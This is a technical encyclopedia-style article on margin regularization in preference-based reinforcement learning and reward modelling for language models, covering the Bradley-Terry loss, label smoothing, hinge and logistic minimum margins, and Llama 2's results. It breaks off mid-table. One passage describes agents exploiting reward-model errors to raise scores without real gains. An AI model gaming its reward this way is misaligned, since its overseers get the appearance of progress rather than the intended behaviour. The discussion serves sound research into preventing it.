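# Margin regularization in preference-based reinforcement learning

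## What is a preference margin in reward learning?

Preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) trains an artificial agent on judgements of which of two behaviours is better. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a formula that scores what the agent does, and the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write that formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. A programmer would have to define success in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough approximation can produce an agent that satisfies the formula but not the person. Comparing behaviours is easier, since someone who cannot define a good backflip can still watch two attempts and pick the better one.

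PbRL fits a reward model to a collection of choices between behaviours, and the agent then trains on the rewards the model outputs. Margin regularization changes the reward model's loss, the quantity that training minimizes, to control how far apart the model scores the preferred and rejected behaviours. The name covers two operations with opposite effects, and "margin" itself has at least three meanings in the literature.

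### How an agent learns from comparisons

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) divides the procedure into four repeating phases. First, the agent acts, initially at random, and the software records its behaviour. A labeller then compares pairs of segments, which are short stretches of this behaviour, and either picks one or calls them equal. Next, an optimizer adjusts the reward model, usually a neural network that assigns a number to every step, until its numbers match the labeller's choices. Finally, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent on those numbers, and the cycle repeats with the agent's new behaviour.

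People do only a small share of the work. Christiano and colleagues showed people clips of one to two seconds, and each comparison took three to five seconds on average. Their simulated robots trained on 700 comparisons. *STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a method that limits the margin, used 100 to 4,000 labelled pairs per task. For tasks where the agent gathers its own experience, it replaced the person with a scripted teacher, a program that reads the simulator's true reward and always picks the segment with more of it.

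The sum of the rewards over a segment is its return, and nearly all of this work assumes that people choose by return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, think this assumption is wrong. They describe one car speeding towards a brick wall that it has not yet hit, and another that escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the scrape has reduced the reward so far, so the first car's segment has the higher return, yet most people would presumably prefer the second. Their alternative model scores a segment by how far its decisions fall short of the best available ones. Researchers still use the standard assumption because it is convenient, and *OPRIDE* (2026) relies on it in the same form as most earlier work.

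### From a gap to a probability

That form is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the chance of someone preferring segment A to segment B depends only on the gap between their returns, R(A) − R(B):

P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(g) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g)).

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work in much the same way, since the difference between two players' Elo points predicts how often one beats the other.

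Training maximizes the probability that the model assigns to the recorded choices. For a pair with a clear winner, this means minimizing the cross-entropy loss, −log σ(gap), where the gap is the model's return for the preferred segment minus its return for the rejected one.

| Gap | Probability of the recorded choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
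| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 |

The loss is large when the model ranks a pair incorrectly. It flattens out once the ranking is correct but never reaches zero, so increasing the gap from 5 to 6 still lowers it slightly. If the labeller rated the segments equal, the target is 0.5 for each, and the loss is lowest at a gap of zero.

The model's predictions depend only on the gap between two returns. Adding ten points to every return changes nothing, whereas doubling every reward doubles every gap and turns a 73% prediction into an 88% one. The size of a gap therefore has a meaning, at least if people choose in the way the model assumes. Christiano and colleagues doubted that people follow it exactly, because a tired rater makes mistakes even on easy pairs. They therefore assumed a 10% chance of a random answer, which keeps every predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95.

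### Three quantities called a margin

The true gap, also called preference strength, is the difference in return under the reward that the labeller has in mind. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) points out that a choice shows the direction of a preference but not its strength. Repeated choices by a noisy labeller would reveal the strength, because people choose less consistently when the gap is small. A scripted teacher always makes the same choice, whether the true gap is 0.1 or 10. Knox and colleagues proved that noiseless choices based on return may not be enough to recover an equivalent reward function, even with unlimited data.

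The learned gap is the reward model's estimate of the true gap. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) call both quantities "margins", distinguished by a subscript. They state that the model ranks a pair correctly if the learned gap differs from the true gap by less than the size of the true gap. An error of 1 cannot reverse the ranking when the true gap is 3, but it may when the true gap is 0.5.

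In the remaining sense, a margin is an amount that a designer writes into the loss. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which covers a widely used library for training language models, shows how to add a "margin" column to a dataset by subtracting the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score. The library then uses that number in the loss, so an estimate of the true gap becomes a setting for the learned gap. However, one point on a rating scale need not equal one unit of gap in the Bradley-Terry formula.

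All three margins can differ on a single pair. For example, two clips of a simulated walker might have true returns of 6.0 and 5.5. The true gap is 0.5, so a Bradley-Terry labeller would prefer the first clip about 62% of the time. If the labeller does prefer it, the trained reward model might give the clips returns of 3 and −1, a learned gap of 4, which corresponds to a preference probability of 98%. The designer might also have set a margin of 1 for every pair, including this one, in which raters call one clip "slightly better". The pair's margin is then 0.5, 4 or 1, depending on whether "margin" means the true gap, the learned gap or the designer's setting.

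### Limiting the gap and demanding a minimum

Bai and colleagues limit the learned gap by training on slightly uncertain labels, which makes the loss lowest at a finite gap and higher beyond it. This finite target is a margin cap. *Llama 2* (2023), the report on Meta's language models of that name, describes a reward model trained with a minimum margin. The loss subtracts an amount from the gap, so a correct ranking alone no longer gives the usual low loss.

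A cap and a minimum margin have opposite effects on the walker pair, where the learned gap is 4. At the default setting Bai and colleagues list, the cap is about 2.9, so their loss would push the gap down. A minimum margin of 1 would push it up, about two and a half times as hard as the ordinary loss does at that point.

Yet both are treated as regularization, the general term for restraints that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. Bai and colleagues present their cap as a way to prevent overfitting. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), covers Llama 2's minimum margin in its chapter on regularization. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) tests softened labels and an added margin on the same data, separately and together, and recommends combining them for pairs with a strong preference.

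The word comes from classification, where it had the second sense. A support vector machine separates two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest empty strip between them, and the margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. The usual training loss penalizes examples on the wrong side of the boundary and those on the right side that lie too close to it. Ranking methods applied the same idea to pairs: the better item must score higher than the worse one by a set amount before the loss drops to zero. Later work let the amount vary, and *APLOT* (2025) mentions versions that adjust it to the similarity of the classes or the difficulty of the example. All of these require a minimum, so Llama 2's loss follows from them most directly. Bai and colleagues also credit "margin learning theory", but their appendix traces the technique to work on image classifiers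 by Szegedy and colleagues, the source of what is now called label smoothing. A support vector machine also penalizes large weights, so it cannot meet the required margin just by scaling up all its scores, but the plain reward-model loss has no such penalty.

### What overfitting means for a reward model

A reward model overfits when fitting its training labels more closely makes it worse at predicting labels for unseen pairs. Usually, the training loss keeps falling while the loss on held-out pairs rises, as *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* reports for strongly preferred pairs. Christiano and colleagues held out part of the data for each reward model and tuned a penalty on the weights to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. For language models, Lambert advises going through the data only once.

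Whether a reward model appears to overfit also depends on which held-out pairs are used to test it. When Kaufmann and colleagues trained an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model on text preferences, two passes over the training data gave a better result than three on held-out pairs from the same dataset, but three passes gave a better result on an outside benchmark.

This literature also uses "overfitting" for several faults that a margin might affect differently. One is misranking, where the model prefers the wrong segment in a new pair. The natural measure is accuracy, the share of new pairs on which the learned and true gaps have the same sign. Large learned gaps don't guarantee high accuracy. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on the same pairs. The model trained on HH-RLHF had a larger average gap than the one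 trained on SHP (10.8 versus 8.8) but lower accuracy (74% versus 78%). They attribute this to SHP covering the kinds of comparison in the test much better.

The same researchers did find, with synthetic data, that larger margins make ranking easier to learn, especially when there are few labels. They enlarged the true margins by changing the scores to be learned and the data generated from them. They didn't change the loss, so this result isn't evidence for Llama 2's loss.

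A reward model can be overconfident even if it ranks every pair correctly. Multiplying a perfect model's output by ten leaves its accuracy unchanged but makes its probabilities far too extreme. Kaufmann and colleagues propose a separate measure for the size of gaps, the correlation between the absolute values of the true and learned gaps. It shows whether strong preferences get larger gaps than weak ones, but it doesn't detect uniform stretching. Detecting that requires checking the predicted probabilities. However, a scripted teacher always picks the higher return, so a 99.9% prediction on a nearly tied pair may be right about the label and still give the agent a badly inflated reward difference.

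The agent can also exploit the reward model's errors, because it searches for whatever the model scores highly, including behaviour the model overrates because no labelled pair resembled it. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers split a preference dataset in half and fitted a reward model to each half. A language model trained against one reward model kept improving by that model's scores, but after about 150,000 training samples the gains stopped carrying over to the other. In control tasks, Christiano and colleagues found that collecting fresh comparisons during training kept the agent from exploiting such errors. Bai and colleagues add a second regularizer for a separate problem, in which errors in the agent's own learning make it overestimate the long-run value of its actions. Gains from their full method therefore cannot all count as evidence for the margin cap.

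A cap on the margin mainly targets overconfidence, while a minimum margin is meant to help with ranking. This difference in purpose partly explains why both can seem sensible even though they are opposite changes. Experiments are needed to determine whether either one reduces exploitation.

### Why experiments on language models count

Much of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the branch of PbRL used to train chatbots. In RLHF, a labeller compares two whole responses to the same prompt instead of two segments. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses the loss given above, with response scores in place of returns. A cap or a minimum therefore has the same mathematical effect on −log σ(gap) in both settings.

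A language reward model usually gives one unbounded score to a complete response. In the control experiments of Bai and colleagues, by contrast, the reward for each step lies between −1 and 1, and a segment has 50 steps. The gap between two segments' total rewards therefore can't exceed 100, and an average difference of 0.1 per step already produces a gap of 5, or 99.3% confidence that the higher-scoring segment is preferred. The agent then trains on the rewards for individual steps, which the comparison did not determine separately.

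The starting points also differ. A language reward model builds on a network already trained on enormous amounts of text, and the chatbot's training normally includes a penalty for drifting far from its original behaviour. A simulated walker typically begins with random movements and has to change them a great deal, so its reward model often has to score situations unlike those in the labelled pairs.

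The amount of data may matter most. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta dropped the minimum margin from its next generation of reward models because the improvement shrank as the preference data grew. A margin could still help a team with only 100 labelled pairs of a running cheetah. It could also do more harm there, since each mistaken label is one per cent of the data.

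## How is limiting the margin meant to prevent overfitting?

Margin caps are proposed because the ordinary loss never reaches zero. A model that already ranks every training pair correctly can still lower its loss by doubling all its rewards, even though this changes no ranking. Bai and colleagues call the objective "ill-posed" for this reason. They say it makes the model overconfident about the few pairs in its training set, so it predicts poorly on new pairs.

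The claim about the loss can be checked with calculus and is mostly correct. Showing that wide gaps lead to poor predictions requires a further argument about small samples, which other researchers have made but Bai and colleagues do not.

### How far the gap grows

The appendix to *STAR* sets the predicted probability of the recorded choice to exactly 1 and solves for the two returns. It concludes that the preferred segment's return, A, stays constant while the rejected segment's return, B, falls to minus infinity. That is only one of the solutions. The condition is e^A / (e^A + e^B) = 1, and dividing the top and bottom by e^A gives 1 / (1 + e^(B−A)) = 1, so only the difference A − B has to diverge. A could also rise while B stays constant. Gradient descent on the loss pushes A up and B down with equal strength, 1 − σ(A − B).

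Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the rewards never become literally infinite. In their experiments, limits on each step's reward keep the gap to at most 100, so it cannot diverge. But that ceiling is far too high to restrain the model, which at a gap of 100 would put the chance of the opposite choice at about 4 in 10^44. The open-source reward-learning library imitation clips gaps at 50 to prevent numerical overflow, which still allows probabilities as small as 2 × 10^−22.

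The gap's growth also slows long before it reaches any ceiling. If an optimizer adjusted the gap directly, in small steps proportional to the slope of the loss, the gap would grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Getting from 0 to 10 would take about 145 times as long as getting from 0 to 5. Real training slows less, because each change to a network's weights moves many gaps at once, and because the optimizer Adam rescales its steps, so a small slope does not necessarily mean a small step.

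For the margin to grow without limit, the model must also be able to fit every label. If a labeller compares the same two segments ten times and prefers the first in seven cases, widening the margin improves the fit to seven labels and worsens it for three. The ordinary loss is then lowest at a finite margin of log(7/3), or about 0.85, even without regularization. In PbRL for control, however, labels rarely contradict each other so directly, because the same pair seldom comes up twice. The reward networks are also large for the amount of data. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark that tests PbRL algorithms against simulated teachers, uses reward networks with three layers of 256 units. Such a network has more than 100,000 weights, and Bai and colleagues train on as few as 50 labels.

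### Why small samples turn wide gaps into errors

Wide margins do not by themselves produce wrong rankings. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) links the two in its study of why reward models for chatbots get worse on held-out data after one pass through the training set. It attributes the decline to datasets that compare some options often and others hardly at all.

The example has three options. Option 1 has a reward of 1, and options 2 and 3 have a reward of 0. A labeller who follows the Bradley-Terry model prefers option 1 to either of the others about 73% of the time. The dataset contains 1,000 of this labeller's comparisons between options 1 and 2, but only one between options 1 and 3.

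Over the 1,000 comparisons, option 1 wins about 731 times. The ordinary loss is lowest where the predicted probability equals the observed frequency, which gives a gap of log(731/269), or 1.00. This is the true gap, and chance typically moves the estimate by only about 0.07. But after a single comparison, the observed frequency is either 100% or 0%. If option 1 wins, the loss keeps falling as its lead over option 3 grows without limit. If option 3 wins, which happens 27% of the time, the loss keeps falling as option 3 is wrongly given an ever larger lead. An agent that maximizes the learned reward then picks option 3, which is worth nothing.

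Zhu and colleagues turn the example into a theorem. For any dataset of more than 500 comparisons, they construct a three-option problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, full training produces a model whose average loss on fresh comparisons exceeds that of the true reward by an arbitrarily large amount. Each of the n comparisons has a 1-in-n chance of involving option 3. The chance that exactly one does is about 37%, the chance that the worse option wins that comparison is 27%, and the product is just under 10%.

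The "arbitrarily large" result holds only if training continues until the gap is infinite. Option 3 appears in so few comparisons that, with 1,000 comparisons in total, a gap of −10 would raise the average loss by only about 0.007. A corollary states that, with the same probability of at least 0.09, an agent that maximizes the learned reward ends up with an option worth 1 less than the best. Any negative gap between options 1 and 3, however small, is enough to cause this.

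The researchers also reproduced the pattern in language models. They treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth and drew labels for pairs in a public dataset by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to its scores. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, ranging from 125 million to 3 billion parameters. Under the ordinary loss, the smaller models began to overfit after one or two passes through the data.

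This explanation suits human labellers, who are inconsistent, better than it suits the simulated tasks in *STAR*. A scripted teacher never picks the segment with the lower return, so near-certainty about the label is justified. A large network can still overfit, because many reward functions fit all 100 labels, including some that reward an accidental feature of the preferred segments, such as a particular leg position. The theorem does not cover this problem, because each option in it has a separate reward and no network generalizes from one option to another.

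A cap might help in another way. Under the ordinary loss, training on a correctly ranked pair keeps strengthening whatever features separate its two segments. With a finite target, this stops once the gap is wide enough. Whether the model then ranks new pairs better depends on the direction of the learned weights as well as their size, so it can't be determined from the algebra for a single pair.

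### From softened labels to a finite gap

Preference margin regularization (PMR) changes only the labels. The preferred segment's label drops from 1 to 1 − ε and the rejected segment's rises from 0 to ε, where ε is a small number that the designer chooses. A pair that the labeller called equal keeps its labels of 0.5. For a pair with a clear winner and a learned gap g, the cross-entropy loss becomes

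L(g) = −(1 − ε) log σ(g) − ε log σ(−g).

The term with weight 1 − ε rewards the model for agreeing with the labeller, and the term with weight ε rewards it for leaving some probability on the other choice. The slope of −log σ(g) is σ(g) − 1, and the slope of −log σ(−g) is σ(g). Combining them with their weights gives

dL/dg = (1 − ε)(σ(g) − 1) + ε σ(g) = σ(g) − (1 − ε).

The slope is zero where the predicted probability of the recorded choice equals 1 − ε. Solving for the gap gives the optimum

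g* = log((1 − ε) / ε).

Below g* the slope is negative and training widens the gap. Above g* it is positive and training narrows the gap.

Because log σ(−g) equals log σ(g) − g, the PMR loss equals −log σ(g) + εg, which is the ordinary loss plus a penalty of ε for every unit of gap. Once the ranking is right, the benefit of widening the gap shrinks almost exponentially while the penalty per unit stays constant, so at some point widening it further increases the total loss.

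| ε | Target gap | Average difference per step over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 0.09 |
| 0.05 | 2.94 | 0.06 |
| 0.10 | 2.20 | 0.04 |

Bai and colleagues list 0.05 as their default ε. Since rewards run from −1 to 1, the corresponding difference of 0.06 per step is about 3% of the largest possible difference. The target applies to the whole segment, so the difference per step depends on the segment's length. In the human-labelled data they use for some tasks, segments last 100 steps, and the same ε corresponds to a difference of only 0.03 per step.

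At a gap of g = 5, σ(g) is 0.993. The ordinary loss still has a slope of −0.007 there, so minimizing it widens the gap slightly. With ε = 0.05, the slope is +0.043, so minimizing the loss narrows the gap, and the gradient is more than six times as large.

### A target, not a limit

Bai and colleagues describe the result as a "bounded margin", but the loss does not prevent a gap from exceeding g*. It pushes an excessive gap back only weakly, with a strength that never exceeds ε however large the gap, whereas the push on a badly misranked pair approaches 1 − ε. At the default setting, one such pair can outweigh 19 pairs with excessive gaps if they all act on the same weights.

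Overshooting is sometimes unavoidable, because the formula for g* treats each pair separately. Suppose a labeller ranks segment A above B, B above C and A above C. The gap between A and C must equal the sum of the other two, so the three gaps cannot all equal the target of 2.94. If the model can set the three returns freely, the total loss is lowest when the neighbouring gaps are about 2.3, below the target, and the outer gap is about 4.6, well above it. This seems desirable, since A and C ought to be further apart than either is from B.

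In the three-option example, a finite target makes the model less overconfident but does not correct its ranking. Suppose option 3 wins its only comparison. With ε at 0.05, the model puts option 3 ahead of option 1 by 2.94, whereas the ordinary loss would make the lead infinite. The average loss on fresh comparisons of those two options is then finite, at 2.2, against 0.58 for the true reward. But option 1 leads option 2 by only about 0.9, and option 3 still has the highest score, so an agent that maximizes the score still picks option 3.

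Stopping training early corrects this. Zhu and colleagues show that if all options start with equal rewards, a single step of gradient descent spaces them in proportion to their wins minus their losses. Option 1 has 731 wins and 270 losses, a balance of +461, while option 3 has a balance of +1 from its one lucky win, so option 1 gets a much higher reward. This gives some theoretical support to the common advice to train a reward model on its data only once.

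Zhu and colleagues' own remedy also softens labels, but by an amount that depends on the evidence. After each pass through the data, their method moves every label part of the way towards the model's current prediction:

new label = (1 − β) × old label + β × σ(gap),

where β sets the speed. For a pair with many comparisons, the gap reaches roughly the right value before the labels have moved much. For a pair with few comparisons, the gap barely leaves zero, so the label drifts towards 0.5 and the model ends up treating the pair as a tie. In the language-model experiments, the held-out loss kept falling under this method after it had started to rise under the ordinary loss. The method does need a sensible stopping point, however. In the researchers' simplified equations for a single pair, the only state that lasts forever is a gap of zero and a label of 0.5, so endless training would erase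 everything the model had learned. In practice they went back to the best version of the model, as judged on separate validation data, after each pass.

PMR treats well-supported and poorly supported pairs alike, so it distorts true gaps even when data are plentiful. With unlimited comparisons of every pair by a Bradley-Terry labeller, the ordinary loss recovers the true gaps. PMR at ε = 0.05 turns a true gap of 1 into 0.89, a true gap of 2 into 1.68 and a true gap of 5 into 2.82. This preserves their order but shrinks the largest gaps the most. A cap therefore reduces sensitivity to individual labels but introduces a permanent distortion, a tradeoff that looks best when labels are few.

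### Label smoothing under another name

PMR uses the same formula as label smoothing. The version by Szegedy and colleagues takes a fraction α of the label and spreads it evenly over all the classes. With two classes and α = 0.1, the labels 1 and 0 become 0.95 and 0.05, as in PMR with ε = 0.05.

*Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via Aligned Experience Estimation* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by much the same team, applies the same rule, with λ in place of ε, and calls it label smoothing. It already includes the argument that the ordinary loss drives the gap towards infinity. The scores reported for its method on the offline tasks, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset, are identical to those in *STAR*. The 2025 paper adds the explicit formula for g* and describes the technique as a margin. The formula is useful because it converts a setting such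 as 0.05 into units of reward. The new name can mislead, however, because it suggests a different technique and hides earlier results on label smoothing.

Some of those results come from the same family of algorithms. *STAR* builds on PEBBLE, a widely used PbRL algorithm from 2021. An appendix to *B-Pref* reports training PEBBLE with labels of 0.9y + 0.05, where y is the original label, which is again PMR with ε = 0.05. The smoothing was meant instead to cope with a simulated teacher that makes mistakes, and its gains were "marginal".

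### Why random answers are a different assumption

*B-Pref* describes its softened labels as following Christiano and colleagues, who assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. The constants do match. But Christiano and colleagues applied them to the model's prediction, whereas label smoothing applies them to the label. Under their assumption, the probability of the recorded choice is 0.9σ(g) + 0.05, and the loss is

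−log(0.9σ(g) + 0.05).

The table compares how strongly each loss changes the gap. A positive number means the loss widens the gap in favour of the recorded choice, and a negative number means the loss narrows it.

| Learned gap | Ordinary loss | PMR, ε = 0.05 | 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.993 | 0.943 | 0.107 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.831 | 0.601 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.069 | 0.112 |
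| 2.94 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.047 |
| 5 | 0.007 | −0.043 | 0.006 |

Under the error model, the loss keeps falling towards a floor of 0.051 as the gap grows, so the optimal gap for a consistently labelled pair is still infinite and the margin is not capped. The error model mainly affects pairs where the model being trained strongly disagrees with the label. At a gap of −5, the push towards the recorded choice is about a ninth of what it is under the ordinary loss, which in effect treats the label as a probable mistake. PMR hardly changes the push on these pairs and acts mainly on those that the model already ranks correctly.

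With plenty of data, the two methods even change the estimated gap in opposite directions. For example, if a pair has a true gap of 2 and the labeller answers at random 10% of the time, the better segment wins 84% of the comparisons, rather than the 88% expected without random answers. The ordinary loss fits the 84% and gives a gap of 1.68. The error model accounts for the random answers and recovers the true gap of 2. PMR gives 1.44 because, averaged over many comparisons, smoothing the labels has the same effect as adding more random answers.

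The imitation library implements the error model through an option called "noise_prob", the assumed probability that a preference is random. It defaults to zero, which gives the ordinary loss.

### Other ways to keep gaps finite

A designer can also penalize large rewards directly. *Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) describes a method that has no separate reward network and computes rewards from the agent's own estimates of long-run value. The method penalizes the squared size of the rewards "to prevent unbounded reward values", the problem that Bai and colleagues diagnose. The penalty also guarantees that training converges.

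Unlike PMR, such a penalty responds to the amount of evidence. In a simplified version, the penalty is 0.05 times the sum of the two squared returns, and the labeller always prefers the same segment. The best gap is about 2.1 after one comparison, 3.9 after ten and 7.8 after a thousand, because the accumulated loss from the labels increasingly outweighs the fixed penalty. PMR's target is 2.94 in all three cases. If the problem is that a few comparisons produce unwarranted confidence, as Zhu and colleagues argue, then the penalty arguably addresses it more directly. Its drawback is that its strength relative to the labels changes as the dataset grows, whereas PMR's target stays the same and is easy to interpret.

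Language-model researchers arrived at a fixed target from another direction. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. It applies the ordinary loss to an implicit reward, which measures how far training has raised or lowered a response's log-probability relative to the original model. The gap in this implicit reward can run away just as it does in a reward model. IPO (identity preference optimization), which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, replaces the logistic loss with a squared error. If h is the difference in log-probability changes between the preferred and the rejected response, the loss for a pair is

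(h − 1/(2τ))²,

where τ controls how close the chatbot stays to the original model. A τ of 0.17 gives a target of 2.94, the same number as PMR's default, though in units of log-probability instead of return.

IPO's squared error pushes equally hard on gaps that are too wide or too narrow by the same amount, and harder the further the gap is from the target. A gap that is 4.94 too wide therefore gets the same push as one that is 4.94 too narrow, although the narrow one, at −2, ranks the pair incorrectly. PMR pushes about 17 times as hard on the misranked pair as on the pair with the wide gap. It keeps most of the ordinary loss's emphasis on ranking pairs correctly, while IPO comes closer to holding each pair at a fixed gap.

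Even a firmly enforced target does not prevent some kinds of overfitting. In *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), language models first learned common-sense and mathematical tasks, then trained on human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Both DPO and IPO showed signs of overfitting, as preference training worsened performance on the earlier tasks. Adding a penalty for departing from the original model reduced the problem. A target margin fixes only the gap between two responses, so both can become less likely together, and it does not directly constrain how the model answers unrelated questions.

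## What changes when the loss demands a minimum margin?

A reward model trained with a minimum margin of 1 still has to widen a reward gap of 0.1, even though it already ranks the pair correctly. The two main forms of this requirement differ in what happens after the model meets it.

### Hinge and logistic losses

The older way is the hinge loss,

max(0, m − gap),

where m is the required margin. The loss falls in a straight line as the gap widens, reaches zero when the gap equals m and stays there. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a review of the field, describes an early method that summarized each trajectory as a list of features and scored it by a weighted sum. A ranking support vector machine chose the weights by applying the hinge loss to the labeller's comparisons. *SLiC-HF* (2023) uses the same formula to fine-tune a language model on human preferences.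 Its gap is the difference between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, and a second term in the loss keeps the model close to its starting point.

Llama 2's reward model uses a logistic form instead:

−log σ(gap − m).

This is the ordinary loss with m added to the rejected option's score before the comparison. The table shows how strongly each loss widens the gap. For the hinge loss, a gap of exactly m counts as wide enough.

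| Gap | Hinge, m = 0 | Hinge, m = 1 | Logistic, m = 0 | Logistic, m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

The hinge loss needs a positive margin, because with m = 0 a model that gives every option the same reward has zero loss.

The hinge loss stops widening the gap once it reaches m, as *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) points out in comparing SLiC-HF with the usual logistic loss. If the labels are consistent, the hinge loss does not shrink wider gaps either, whereas preference margin regularization (PMR) does.

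The logistic form never stops widening the gap. If an optimizer adjusted the gap directly in small steps, a margin of 3 would eventually make it about 3 wider than the ordinary loss would after the same number of steps. A logistic minimum margin therefore does not prevent the unlimited growth that PMR's designers object to, and it makes the gaps larger at every stage.

The two losses also behave differently when labels conflict. Suppose a Bradley-Terry labeller compares the same two options many times, and the true reward gap is 1, so the better option wins 73% of the comparisons. The ordinary loss recovers this gap. If the loss subtracts a margin of 1 in every comparison, whichever option wins, the gap that minimizes it is 1.65, and with a margin of 3 it is 3.54. A true gap of 5 becomes 5.99 with a margin of 1, while a true gap of zero stays at zero.

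With the hinge loss, the best gap in this example is exactly m, and it would still be m if the better option won 95% of the time. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) extends the hinge to labels between 0 and 1, such as 0.73, but the best gap is still m for any label above 0.5. The hinge therefore discards the information about preference strength in the win frequencies.

Few recent reward models use a minimum margin. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) tried a hinge loss and a squared-error loss with a margin, among other alternatives meant to widen the gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses, but defines its main loss as the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

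### What Llama 2 found

Meta's raters had to choose one of two responses and then rate how much better it was on a four-point scale. The required margin depended on that rating. *Llama 2* compares two sets of margins against the ordinary loss, using the helpfulness reward model. The percentages are accuracies on held-out pairs.

| Rating | Small margin | Large margin | Accuracy, no margin | Accuracy, small | Accuracy, large |
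|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0 | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All pairs | – | – | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The gain is largest on the clearest pairs, where the large margin removes about one mistake in 13. Most of that gain comes from the small margin, and tripling it adds only 0.3 points. On the nearly tied pairs, the large margin does slightly worse than no margin. Those pairs have a required margin of zero in both versions, so their loss did not change. Any harm must have come through the network's shared weights, as training focused more on separating the other pairs.

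These differences are small. Meta held out 1,000 examples from each of 14 weekly batches. Even if this test used all 14,000, chance would move each overall accuracy by about 0.4 points, although testing every model on the same pairs makes the comparison somewhat more precise. The ablation has one figure per setting, without repeated runs or error bars. The pattern across the first three ratings is consistent enough to suggest a real benefit, but the 0.2-point loss on nearly tied pairs could easily be noise.

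The margin helped most on pairs of clearly different responses, where Meta considered accuracy most important for improving the chatbot. These pairs became a smaller share of the data as the project went on. Better versions of the chatbot wrote the later responses, so raters more often found two good answers and marked the difference as negligible.

Adding a margin also pushed the reward model's scores on the test set towards two extremes, and the larger margin made the split more pronounced. *Llama 2*'s appendix warns that this could affect proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for training a chatbot on the reward model's scores, because such algorithms can be sensitive to changes in how rewards are distributed. In a separate test, however, the average scores from Meta's reward models rose with people's ratings of response quality on a seven-point scale, so the scores still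 carried information about quality.

Meta dropped the margin from the loss for Llama 3 because its gains were shrinking, though *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives no figures for this. The rest of the training objective stayed the same, and Meta continued to filter out pairs with similar responses. For some prompts, people also improved the preferred response by hand, which produced a three-way ranking of edited, preferred and rejected responses. Both steps create clearer comparisons by changing the data instead of adding a term to the loss.

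Some other developers adopted Llama 2's approach. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) lists UltraRM, another language reward model, as using the same kind of margin. It writes the general formula with a coefficient that converts rating points into units of the reward gap. But Lambert notes that there is no standard practice for using preference strength.

### Multiplying the loss instead

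A designer can also use strength ratings without requiring any particular gap. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, multiply the ordinary loss by the rating:

−m log σ(gap),

where m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". They call this the scaled Bradley-Terry loss. It has the same effect as putting two extra copies of every "much better" pair in the dataset.

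Multiplying and subtracting concentrate training on different pairs. The next table shows how strongly each pushes the gap to widen when the rating is 3.

| Learned gap | Ordinary loss | Subtracting 3 | Multiplying by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

Subtracting the margin mainly increases the push on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. At a gap of 3, the push is more than ten times the ordinary one. The push on a badly misranked pair barely changes because it is already close to its maximum of 1. Multiplying the loss instead triples the push on every pair, so most of the increase goes to misranked pairs.

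The weight also distorts the gaps less than a subtracted margin does. If a labeller's choices conflict and all comparisons of a pair carry the same weight, the best gap is the same as under the ordinary loss. If the choices never conflict, the gap still grows without limit, but in the simple case where training adjusts the gap directly in small steps, a weight of 3 eventually adds only about 1.1 to it, while a subtracted margin of 3 adds 3.

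Wang and colleagues trained reward models with all three losses on 6,766 pairs. They ran the comparison twice, first starting from a language model with 70 billion parameters, then from a reward model that had already learned to predict helpfulness ratings. They tested the resulting models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model has to score the better of two responses higher.

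| Starting point | Ordinary loss | Subtracted margin | Multiplied loss |
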